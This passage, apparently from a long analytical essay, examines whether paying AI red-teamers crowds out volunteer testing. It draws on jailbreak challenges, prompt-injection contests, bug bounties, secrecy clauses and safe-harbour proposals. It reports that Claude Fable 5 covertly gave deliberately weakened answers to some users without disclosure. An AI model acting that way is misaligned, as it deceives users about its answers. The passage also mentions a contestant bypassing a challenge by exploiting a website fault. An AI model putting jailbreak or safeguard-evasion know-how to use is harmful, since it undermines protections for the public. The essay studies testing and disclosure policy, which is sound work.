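The relief did not last. On 26 October curl began handling all but its most serious flaws in public, partly to attract more help, because its main maintainers were close to their limit (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). On 5 November an automated email from Anthropic, whose free scanning service curl had joined, listed 45 possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated all but one as low severity. Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that other people with AI tools would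 probably have found and reported the same flaws separately.

Several people with the same tools often find the same flaw. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the open-source project HAProxy, has seen this too, according to Elektroniktidningen. In the discussion under Stenberg's LinkedIn post, he wrote that maintainers are gradually giving up the custom of keeping such flaws secret until a fix is ready. A volunteer may now spend a weekend on a flaw and then learn that others had already reported it. She could give up for that reason even if she still enjoys the search, as the Python maintainers may have done when outsiders found the bugs first.

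Outsiders can't tell whether a volunteer stopped because the company was slow to reply or because a bounty put them off, but the company could tell from its own records. If volunteers who got an answer within a day keep coming back and those who waited ten weeks do not, the company needs more reviewers. If both groups leave after a bounty opens, and similar volunteers at companies without one stay, the money is a more likely cause. Public bounties make slow replies worse because they bring in more invalid reports. On HackerOne, they have attracted about 3.5 times as many researchers as invitation-only bounties but at least ten times as many invalid reports, according to Sridhar and Ng.

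## What happened when AI testing was paid

The curl project stopped paying for reports while people were still sending them. Anthropic instead started paying during a public test of its safeguards in February 2025, adding cash prizes two days after the test opened. The prizes may have attracted some people and put off others, but Anthropic published figures only for the whole week, so outsiders can't compare the unpaid days with the paid ones.

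### Anthropic's public challenge

On 3 February, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online, protected by new classifiers, and invited anyone to attack it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader, also based on Claude, judged each answer, so participants soon knew whether they had succeeded.

On 5 February, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass them all, and a team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, was the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. The other two entrants had not qualified for a prize, but Anthropic rewarded them too, raising the total from $30,000 to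 $55,000.

HackerOne's figure of 339 participants includes only people who passed at least one question. Anthropic reported that 13,960 people tried the challenge and spent more than 10,000 hours on it in total. The 339 spent about 3,700 of those hours, an average of 11 hours each, while everyone else averaged about half an hour.

Almost all of this work was unpaid. The $55,000 in prizes comes to about $5.50 for each hour people spent, and four entrants received all of it, so Anthropic got thousands of hours of free testing. Some of the unpaid testers may have taken part only because they hoped to win, so their hours aren't evidence of intrinsic motivation. The hours from the first two days would be better evidence for premise 1, that people do much of the valuable testing from intrinsic motives.

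### Why Pliny the Liberator stayed out

Pliny, one of the best-known jailbreakers, gave up partway through the challenge, and the prizes made no difference. Pliny told Latent Space that people on Twitter had urged Pliny to try, and that an adapted old jailbreak got through about four levels. A fault in the website then let Pliny resubmit the same answer and reach the final screen, which Pliny showed in a posted video. Anthropic replied that it had fixed the fault and that nobody had won yet, and invited people to keep trying.

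Pliny now had to start again from the first level, and asked, "what's in it for me at this point?" Pliny also asked whether Anthropic would publish the attacks that the public was giving it for free. Pliny expected the company to offer a bounty instead, and refused to take part unless it published the data. Anthropic added prizes but did not publish the data, so Pliny did not compete for them. In its account, Anthropic gives no reason for adding the prizes, and Pliny's complaint may not have been the cause.

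By this account, Pliny lost interest before any money was involved. Pliny complained that the website had wiped out several levels of progress and that a company was keeping the results of unpaid work. The security researchers behind "No More Free Bugs" had a complaint similar to the second, but they wanted to be paid, whereas Pliny wanted the results published.

Pliny doesn't object to prizes as such. Pliny later helped create a set of challenges for HackAPrompt, a jailbreaking contest with cash prizes, on the condition that the organisers published the data, which they did. Anthropic might have gained more from Pliny by publishing its data than by doubling the prize. Publication would have risked letting other people use the jailbreaks, but Pliny said a delay beforehand would be acceptable.

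We don't know whether anyone followed Pliny's example. Losing one of 13,960 participants would barely change the total, but it could matter more for the findings if that person is unusually good at universal jailbreaks.

### Why the totals can't show what the prizes did

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 people tried the challenge on Monday, 3,000 on Tuesday and 4,000 on Wednesday, when the prizes were announced. The prizes could have caused Wednesday's rise, but so could Pliny's video or a news story. The number could also have fallen on Wednesday without the prizes putting anyone off, because most people try a new website in its first day or two.

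Separating newcomers from people who had already taken part would help. Suppose that 1,500 of Wednesday's 4,000 participants had also come on Monday or Tuesday. If 2,000 early participants would have returned in a similar challenge without prizes, the announcement may have driven away 500 volunteers. The daily total would not show this loss because it includes newcomers. This would give some support to premise 2, that payment weakens people's motives, but not to premise 3, because the newcomers would more than replace the people who left.

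Anthropic would need to publish how many new and returning people took part each day, how many hours they spent and which levels they passed. Even these figures would not show whether the prizes had a lasting effect, because the challenge closed on 10 February and nobody could carry on without a prize. A researcher would have to find out whether the people who started on Monday were still testing other models for free a few months later, and compare them with people from an unpaid challenge.

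Psychologists would expect the extra $25,000 to do the least harm to the entrants' interest, because the two who received it did not know it was coming. In the experiments that Lehtivuori combined, unexpected rewards had no significant effect on interest. But both entrants knew about the main prizes when they cleared the last level.

Anthropic's invitation-only bounty of 2024 had no unpaid period. Its 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, about 16 hours each, or less than two hours a week. The 339 people in the public challenge averaged 11 hours in a single week. The difference is probably due more to the deadline than to the money. The two groups also differ because Anthropic counted invited testers as active if they had made at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, whereas the 339 had all succeeded at something.

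The invited testers found no universal jailbreak, and the public found one within a week. Both programmes offered money, so the result does not compare paid with unpaid testing and does not support premise 5, that paid work does not replace what is lost. It also doesn't show that a crowd is better than a selected group, because the invited testers had a harder task. They had to get answers to ten questions instead of eight, and they faced an early version of the safeguards that was harder to get past partly because it refused so many harmless requests.

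### How many people enter prize contests

Gray Swan's contests had more participants when the prizes were larger, as we would expect if money attracts testers. Its first contest, in September and October 2024, offered $40,000 and had 631 participants, according to Gray Swan. The next large one ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as its main sponsor. It offered $171,800 and had almost 2,000 participants, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). A three-week contest on prompt injection in late 2025 again offered $40,000 and had 464 participants, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

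Other organisers' contests fit this pattern less well. Microsoft (2025) offered only $10,000 for a contest on prompt injection, yet 621 people registered, though some probably never started. In a ten-day contest that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in 2025, only 217 of the 504 people who registered were active (b3rt0ll0 z4nn, *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, 2025). If the same share applied to Microsoft's contest, about 270 people took part.

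Learn Prompting, a company that teaches people to use AI models, ran the first HackAPrompt in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts for it, while a later Learn Prompting announcement gives the number of people as more than 3,000. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports that the 2023 public exercise at DEF CON, which offered no money, had 2,244 users.

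| Event | Prize money | People | Attempts or messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | None | 2,244 | 164,208 |
| First HackAPrompt, 2023 | Cash prizes | About 2,800 | 600,000 |
| Gray Swan, September to October 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | 100,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $30,000 promised, $55,000 paid | 13,960 | More than 800,000 |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, March to April 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | 1,800,000 |
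| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | 272,000 |

The event with no prizes had more people than any of Gray Swan's contests, but it took place at a large hacking convention, where thousands of interested people were already there. Publicity and convenience probably explain more of the differences in this table than money does. People needed only a web browser to try Anthropic's challenge, and most of those who tried it left quickly.

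Gray Swan's two $40,000 contests are the most alike, and the later one had 26% fewer participants. Deci would predict this drop if the much larger prizes in between had made people less willing to test for small ones. But the second contest was also less novel and needed different skills, and testers had more contests to choose from by then.

Total attempts nearly tripled even as the number of people fell, because the 464 people in the later contest made about 585 attempts each, compared with about 160 each in 2024. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A volunteer community could lose a quarter of its members and still produce more work, if those who leave are the least active. However, the two contests had different rules, and one long attempt may take more effort than ten short ones.

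OpenAI sponsored the second HackAPrompt, which offered more than $100,000 in prizes, half of it for the part on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, according to Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*. In promotional text, HackAPrompt claims more than 30,000 competitors and 47,000 Discord members, but does not say which contests they entered or how many were active. If the claim is roughly right, interest in jailbreaking contests grew a great deal after 2023.

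### What contestants get besides money

Most people who enter these contests win nothing. Gray Swan (2025) paid 161 people in the spring 2025 contest, about 8% of those who took part. They received an average of just over $1,000, and the highest total among the top ten was $9,262. The contest also had prizes for people who had never broken a model before, so the money did not all go to experts.

The top ten won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, which may have been worth more than the cash. Tagliabue won money in the first HackAPrompt before he beat Anthropic's eight levels, and he now tests models full-time, according to HackAPrompt's promotional text. Gray Swan also runs practice challenges every Wednesday, which its *Proving Ground* advertises as a way to win prize money and get "hired for high-paying security engagements". Anyone who practises for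 this reason is working unpaid because paid work exists.

A little evidence suggests that people still enjoy testing when money is involved. In a web post titled *Gray Swan AI*, a contestant in the company's 2024 contest described being "constantly awed by the camaraderie" among people who were supposedly there for the bounty. The contestant also recalled that everyone raced to break as many models as possible, because the first person to break each one won a prize, and that some topics were well outside the contestant's usual interests. Under Deci's theory, the race and the set topics would be sources of pressure, and the company of other testers would be a reason to stay. One person's account can't show which matters more, and people who disliked the contest had less reason to write about it.

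### Gray Swan's view that fewer people can do the work

By August 2025 Gray Swan had awarded more than $300,000 in cash across all its contests. In October 2026 it offered that much in a single contest. It also ran one prompt injection contest in late 2025 and five more between January and August 2026, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A hobbyist who entered all of these would have had less free time for unpaid testing, even if they were still just as interested in it.

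Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people both able and willing to test leading models had shrunk. In 2024 most of the targets were chatbots, and a clever contestant could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. Contestants now attack agents that browse the web and use other software, and setting up those attacks takes much more technical skill. Fredrikson said the Arena's Discord community of about 15,000 had not shrunk, but only because the company had worked hard to keep people engaged.

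Gray Swan stands to gain if people believe this. It sells testing to AI developers, who may pay more for its community if they think good testers are scarce. Kahn's article appeared on the day Gray Swan relaunched the Arena, and the press release listed in Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes the new contest as a challenge "to Find the Next Generation of AI Red Teamers". Fredrikson's statement that the community would shrink without constant attention is easier to believe, because a company that wants to impress customers has little reason to admit it.

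The Discord membership figure is weak evidence in either direction. People who lose interest in a server often stop reading it without leaving, so membership can stay at 15,000 while activity falls. Only 464 people entered the contest in late 2025, equal to about 3% of the server's membership.

Fredrikson also said that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, announces a game about manipulating AI agents, with $100,000 in prizes. It says that "Anyone who can type can play", though CrowdStrike designed the hardest levels for experts. So beginners can still take part, but they may need weeks of practice before they find anything a developer doesn't already know. That is a bigger obstacle for someone who tests models for fun than for someone who hopes to get a job.

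None of this implies that payment caused the decline. Fredrikson was describing people who compete for prizes, and he blamed the difficulty of the work. If he is right, developers are losing potential paid testers as well as volunteers, and raising the prizes might bring some of them back.

### What OpenAI's safety bounty has paid

Few people have earned money from OpenAI's public safety bounty. A few days after it opened in March 2026, Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that OpenAI had rewarded two findings, paying $500 on average. By about the middle of the year, it had rewarded six, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. That count is probably at least five months old, because the post gives the reward in OpenAI's separate biology bounty as $25,000, which the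 company doubled in July.

OpenAI's security bounty has paid for far more findings than the safety bounty. It had rewarded 417 by the time the safety bounty opened, and its payments averaged about $591 over the previous three months. It also started faster. People had identified 14 vulnerabilities by the day after its April 2023 launch, with an average payment of $1,287.50, according to Fortune (2023).

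*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives three possible reasons for the low number of safety rewards. The first, which it describes as the most likely, is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. The others are that too few people know about the bounty and that OpenAI is rejecting reports to save money. Outsiders can't check these explanations because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why. OpenAI's narrow rules, which exclude ordinary jailbreaks, probably also reduce the number of rewards.

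We can't tell from six payments whether the bounty reduced volunteer work. The number of people who tried and failed would be more informative, since they may have given up a free weekend for nothing. The bounty could have disappointed many volunteers if 2,000 people sent in reports, but it has hardly affected anyone if only 20 did. A reward of $250 is small for skilled work that might take days, and the experiments in *Pay Enough* suggest that small payments carry the most risk. OpenAI's maximum of $7,500 may make people think the work pays better than it usually does.

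Using these payouts as evidence for premise 5 would also require knowing how many flaws volunteers were finding. Six paid findings would be a good return if volunteers had previously reported no similar flaws, but a poor one if they had reported 50 a year for free. OpenAI has not published a figure for volunteer reports before the bounty.

### Other reasons for volunteers to stop

Nobody has shown that volunteer testing of AI models has fallen, and the large contests of 2025 had many participants. If someone did find a fall after developers began to pay, payment might not be the cause, because limits on who gets access to the models could also reduce volunteer testing.

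**Harder targets.** People who test for fun need to succeed sometimes. A hobbyist who failed for weeks, as the invited testers in Anthropic's 2024 bounty did, might well give up. Success rates in Gray Swan's 2025 contests show no clear trend. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the spring contest and about 3.2% in the one late that year. But these averages include weak models as well as strong ones, and the organisers chose new tasks each time, so the difficulty of breaking the best models could have changed a lot without much effect on the averages.

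Developers can now use AI to do some of the testing that volunteers did. OpenAI's engineers use the company's own models to find vulnerabilities and test fixes, Pogorelec reports. A December 2025 study by Stanford and Gray Swan found that specialised AI agents could outperform most human professionals at breaking into real computer systems, at much lower cost. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that beat 154 other teams in a hacking contest and took the $50,000 first prize. The agent's developers ask what such contests still measure if a machine can win them cheaply, and hobbyists might similarly question whether their own unpaid testing is still worthwhile.

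People are still needed, though. In hacking tests that Hack The Box published in August 2026, teams that used AI were faster, but the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). NIST, the US standards agency, argues that contests between people and real models better show how defences will hold up against real attackers. AI tools can also increase unpaid work, as they did at curl, which received more reports, and more accurate ones, after its bounty ended. Automation could therefore reduce the number of volunteers while increasing the number of flaws they find.

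Many people would have lost interest in jailbreaking by 2026 even if no company had ever paid for it, because the novelty faded. In early 2023 almost anything a chatbot did was surprising, and a good jailbreak could spread widely on Twitter. Posts like that are less surprising now. New kinds of product can revive interest for a while, so it is misleading to compare the month after a release with a quiet month a year later.

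These causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | Who would stop first | When they would stop | Effect on models whose developers don't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment weakens motives | People who joined or heard about a paid programme | After payment begins, with no quick recovery when it ends | A fall if the loss of interest is broad |
| Harder targets | Beginners | After a developer improves its safeguards | Little change if those models stay easy to break |
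| Automated testing | People who do routine searches | As the tools improve | A fall there too |
| Fading novelty | Casual users | In the weeks and months after a release | A fall there too |

The effects of payment and difficulty are the hardest to separate, because the two tend to increase together. Fredrikson told Kahn that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent far more on their safeguards than the Chinese developers whose open models were broken within minutes in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the companies that pay most for jailbreaks, and Anthropic has launched bounties to test new safeguards. If hobbyists moved from Claude to an open Chinese model in the month a bounty opened, they could be avoiding the bounty or looking for something they could still break. A researcher would learn more from a developer that started paying testers without changing its safeguards, or that improved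 its safeguards without paying testers.

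## Contract terms, publication and academic research

When a company hires volunteer testers, they may find more flaws than they did unpaid, but the public may hear about fewer. Premise 5, that paid work does not replace what is lost, can therefore hold even if payment weakens nobody's motives. Whether it does depends largely on the terms testers accept. In the earlier worked example, published work fell below its old level if paid testers could publish less than a sixth of their work, even if no other volunteer cut back.

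### What paid testers agree to

The biology bounties have some of the strictest terms. The NDA for OpenAI's April 2026 round covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so it applies to failed attempts as well as successful ones. Someone who tries 300 prompts without success can't publish the list, although it would show other researchers which attacks the safeguards stop.

When OpenAI (2023) set up its Red Teaming Network, it warned applicants that projects could "remain confidential for an indefinite period". Members may still publish research done outside the network. OpenAI noted that it had published many testers' findings itself, in blog posts and in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. But the company chooses which parts of the paid work to publish. In its outside testing campaigns, it also picks the testers, decides which models they see,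 and sets the scope of the work and the format of the final reports. A tester who thinks OpenAI played down a finding in a system card may be unable to reply, because the confidentiality agreement covers the evidence.

Anthropic's security bounty has looser terms. Reporters grant Anthropic "full rights" to use the data in their reports to fix vulnerabilities, including by sharing details with third parties, and Anthropic promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Under that promise, the chemist whose jailbreak was fixed by one developer could have reported it to the three others that never heard of it. But reporters must wait for written confirmation, and the rules set no deadline for it. The rules also don't apply to Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, which requires an NDA.

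A company can also keep results private without a contract if the testing happens on its own website. Anthropic did not publish the attacks from its February 2025 challenge, which is why Pliny refused to compete for the prizes.

Scope rules affect what testers look for. OpenAI may reward a flaw not on its public safety bounty's list if the flaw leads directly to harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Suppose a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Yoruba than in English. This could harm many people, but there may be no single step that fixes it, so a tester who wants a reward would do better to look for something else. If the bounty attracts people who used to study such problems for free, the public will learn less about these problems, even if OpenAI lets its testers publish everything.

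Companies also choose who takes part. Anthropic made its May 2025 bounty invitation-only so that it could give testers timely feedback, a sensible precaution given what happened to curl's reviewers. But *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into its access programmes. Longpre and colleagues worry that companies will favour researchers who share their values. The impression comes from informal conversations, and OpenAI may simply have had too many applications to answer. If companies do prefer friendly testers, the paid work will leave out some questions that critics would ask.

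Paying people does not require any of these terms. At DEF CON in 2024, McGregor and colleagues gave bounties to participants who showed that a model's public documentation needed to change. A larger budget for that exercise would probably have increased public knowledge. The exercise was easier to arrange than it would be at OpenAI, because a non-profit had built the model and had already published it openly.

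### What secrecy costs an academic

Academics need publications to get jobs and grants, so a secrecy clause hurts them more than it hurts a hobbyist. Suppose a PhD student with three free months thinks she has a 1 in 25 chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 biology reward. Trying for it is worth $2,000 on average, but if she fails, she has no money and no paper. If she spends the three months attacking an openly published model instead, she can write a paper about whichever attacks work, and perhaps about why some well-known ones have stopped working.

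Most academics who are judged on their publications would probably ignore a bounty with a secrecy clause, or try it only for a weekend. The clause therefore limits crowding out among the people whose published work the public would miss most. A software engineer who jailbreaks models in the evenings gives up much less by signing, because the engineer's career doesn't depend on publishing papers.

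Secrecy could still affect academics who do sign. A researcher who tests a model under an NDA in March may have a similar idea for her own paper in September. OpenAI's network allows independent publication, but she may not be sure that the idea is independent. A cautious university lawyer might tell her to drop it, and outsiders can't count the papers that researchers decide not to write.

Help that leaves researchers free to publish should encourage volunteer safety research. Through its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI gives researchers credits towards the cost of using its models. A university group that would otherwise pay for 100,000 test prompts itself could use the credits to run a larger study.

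### Company money and the published record

Credits and grants can also change which questions academics study. OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program lets recipients spend the money only on the approved project and requires applicants to disclose related research. Such conditions are common among funders. But OpenAI decides which proposals to approve, so a researcher who needs the money has a reason to propose a question the company wants answered.

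Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) claim in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that much of the academic research on model flaws comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess. They give no count, but the search by Alvarado Garcia and her co-authors found nearly as many published red-teaming projects by universities working with companies as by universities working alone.

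Joint projects show that academics can publish research that companies are involved in, but not whether the companies influenced it. A company might have supplied computing power for a study that the university had already planned, or it might have steered the study away from its own products. To find out, a researcher could track which flaws academic groups studied before and after they received company money, and compare them with similar groups that never received it. If the funded groups published just as many papers but switched to different flaws, the money would have redirected their research without crowding it out.

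Some academics leave universities for companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Bounties for jailbreaks can't have caused this rise, because it happened before they existed. High salaries and access to computing power are more likely reasons. A professor who joins a company stops being a volunteer tester because she has changed jobs, not because she has lost motivation, and she may keep publishing.

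Published work on model flaws has grown greatly since ChatGPT's release. Longpre and colleagues list 20 studies in which outsiders found weaknesses in released models, including several of their own, and 18 of the 20 date from 2023. The studies include work on attacks in languages with little training data, attacks that use persuasion, and ways to remove a model's safeguards by training it further. OpenAI was already paying outside experts to test GPT-4 in early 2023, so confidential paid testing did not prevent public research from growing rapidly.

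This growth is weak evidence against crowding out, because there were also many more models to test and many more people interested in testing them. Suppose that output rose from 20 papers a year to 85, but would have reached 100 without any payments. Observers would see rapid growth and have no reason to suspect that 15 papers were missing. A better test would compare what individual researchers published before and after they first worked for a developer.

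### The safe harbour proposal

Volunteers may also hold back because they fear losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues proposed that AI companies offer people who test released models a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions.

The legal risk comes mainly from two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without permission. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted material. It is unclear how either law applies to a jailbreak. Under the proposal, a company would treat good-faith testing as authorised and waive any terms of service that forbid it.

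Testers would also have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection would depend on how they behaved, so a hobbyist could qualify as easily as a professor. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith.

Account suspensions are harder to prevent, because a company monitoring its users can't easily tell a researcher from someone who wants dangerous information. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or giving suspended users a transparent way to appeal. Appeals would be more useful to hobbyists, who often have no institution to vouch for them.

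Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing pictures, and gave no warning. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

Most of the research they knew about concerned OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models. Researchers can download Llama and run it themselves, so no company can close their account in the middle of a study. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. This pattern suggests that fear of suspension influences which models people test, although both companies' models were also popular and easy to obtain.

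The evidence on deterrence could understate or overstate the effect. It comes from the group's own experience and from colleagues who had gone ahead with safety research. This excludes people who were too worried to start, so the real effect may be larger. But the group was also arguing for a change in policy and had reason to emphasise bad experiences.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Klyman and colleagues. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, though it remained somewhat unclear what this covered. Several other companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until a government made them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

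*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up paper led by Longpre, goes beyond legal protection. It recommends a standard format for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaws, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects. The shared system would help most with withheld findings, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

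In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party sues them. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to a reporter's request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026).

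By then, Anthropic's rules had changed little on the point Longpre and colleagues cared about most. The company still reserved "final and sole discretion" in the May 2026 terms of its security bounty to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking its products "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and the company may respond to a suspected violation with anything from a warning to the loss of the account. The policy's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to such policies.

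Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks, but a cautious hobbyist could reasonably wonder whether this is permission to look for them. Anthropic could settle this with one sentence in its policy, which would cost far less than a bounty.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the page's July update. Both totals include every kind of violation, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so they don't show whether the company bans more testers than it used to. But someone who depends on one account for all their research may well find the increase alarming.

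### The dispute over Fable 5

Outside researchers had several reasons to complain about access to Claude Fable 5 in the weeks after Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. The first complaints were about a paragraph in its 319-page system card. When Fable detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

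Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, called the covert loss of access "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. The next day, Anthropic apologised and promised that flagged requests would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would see when this happened.

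Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the limits themselves, partly because its terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing systems and partly for national security reasons. The change was still important for research, because when a model's answers may be secretly weakened, a tester who gets a poor one can't tell whether the model lacks the ability. Longpre and colleagues had described a similar problem two years earlier, when researchers often couldn't tell whether the model itself had refused a request or a separate filter had blocked it.

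Two days later, the US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter and used to run security at Facebook, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*).

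During the 19-day suspension, volunteers could not test Fable, however motivated they were. No bounty discussed so far has affected unpaid work as much, although volunteers could still test every other model.

Some restrictions remained after the suspension ended. To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic had already made Fable's safeguards more cautious than those of any earlier model. A security researcher who saw this could conclude that reporting a minor jailbreak makes the model less useful for everyone, and keep the next one private.

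Anthropic lifts some of its restrictions on cybersecurity work for vetted users. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, independent researchers and bounty hunters can apply for the lowest of three levels of access. They must show government identification, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. It aims to decide within two days. The lowest level covers defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Only organisations can apply for the levels that allow them to develop attacks.

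The programme should help volunteers who want to use Claude to find flaws in other software. It is much less useful to people who look for flaws in Claude itself, because the ban on unauthorised jailbreaking still applies to them. It also requires people who work under a pseudonym, including some of the best-known jailbreakers, to tell the company who they are.

### Whether bans deter volunteers more than money does

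The Fable dispute shows that researchers care a great deal about access. None of the critics Goldman quotes complained about who got paid. But most of them wanted to use Fable for their own research or objected to Anthropic's power over the industry, and nobody counted how many people stopped testing Anthropic's models as a result.

Restrictions are still likely to deter more people than payment. A ban stops a hobbyist who tests for fun, a student who needs a paper and a campaigner who wants to warn the public, whereas payment is likely to discourage only some of them. The survey of HackerOne's top researchers showed that fear of legal trouble has kept bug hunters from reporting flaws. No survey of similar size has found AI testers giving up because other people were paid.

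Companies enforce their bans on jailbreaking loosely, which weakens this argument. Many people have posted jailbreaks for years without losing their accounts, and some probably enjoy breaking the rules. A ban is likely to have more effect on university researchers, because their ethics committee or lawyers may refuse to approve a study that violates a company's terms.

Companies often restrict outside testing and pay for it at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Suppose a developer opens a private bounty in March and starts banning jailbreakers in April, and public jailbreaks fall by half by June. The best testers may have joined the bounty, the bans may have scared off the rest, or people may have moved to open models, which nobody can take away from them. The effect of the rules would be easier to isolate if a developer extended its safe harbour without offering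 money. OpenAI did roughly this in early 2024, so a researcher could compare the change in the number of academic studies of its models with the change for developers whose rules stayed the same.

### The companies' case for secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the flaws that earn the largest rewards. If someone posted a universal jailbreak for biology on social media, thousands of people could copy it in seconds and get detailed answers that the safeguards are meant to block, including people who could never have found it themselves. Anthropic says it aims to work with its partners to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious users find them.

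Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing creates no additional risk, because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway and keeping flaws secret has long been a poor defence. This argument is persuasive for a hostile government with its own experts, but less so for one person with little skill. It is also more convincing for ordinary software, which is easier to patch than an AI model. A published jailbreak might still work, with small changes, months after the company believed it had fixed the problem.

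But the danger comes mostly from the working prompt and the model's answers. An agreement that covers all findings and communications also hides facts that would help nobody build a weapon, such as how many testers succeeded and how long the company took to respond. Companies could release different parts of a finding at different times:

| Part of the finding | Value to the public | Risk | Possible release |
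|---|---|---|---|
| Number of valid jailbreaks and time taken to fix them | Shows how well the safeguards work | Very low | At once |
| General type of attack | Helps other developers and academics | Moderate until developers fix it | After about 90 days |
| Exact prompts | Let researchers repeat the test | High for weapons, low for most other topics | Later, or only to vetted researchers |
| The model's answers about weapons | Little | High | Never |

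Suppose a tester finds an attack that works on four developers' models. If she publishes it immediately, all four are exposed. If her contract lets her tell only one, the other three may stay exposed for years. If she reports it privately to all four and publishes a general description after 90 days, each has had time to respond and academics can study the method. She also gets a publication, which she may value more than a larger bounty.

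Someone has to decide which findings are too dangerous to publish. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to help companies decide how urgently to respond. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic has invited academics and others to comment on it. The same scores could also determine how long a jailbreak stays secret, so that one that produces rude poems could become public within days while one that helps with a biological weapon stays private.

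A company that scores its own flaws has a reason to rate an embarrassing one as dangerous. An outside body, such as a government testing institute, could review disputed cases. The reviewer would need to see the prompts, but Anthropic already plans to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, so it evidently accepts that some outsiders can hold such information safely.

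## Forms of payment and their effect on unpaid work

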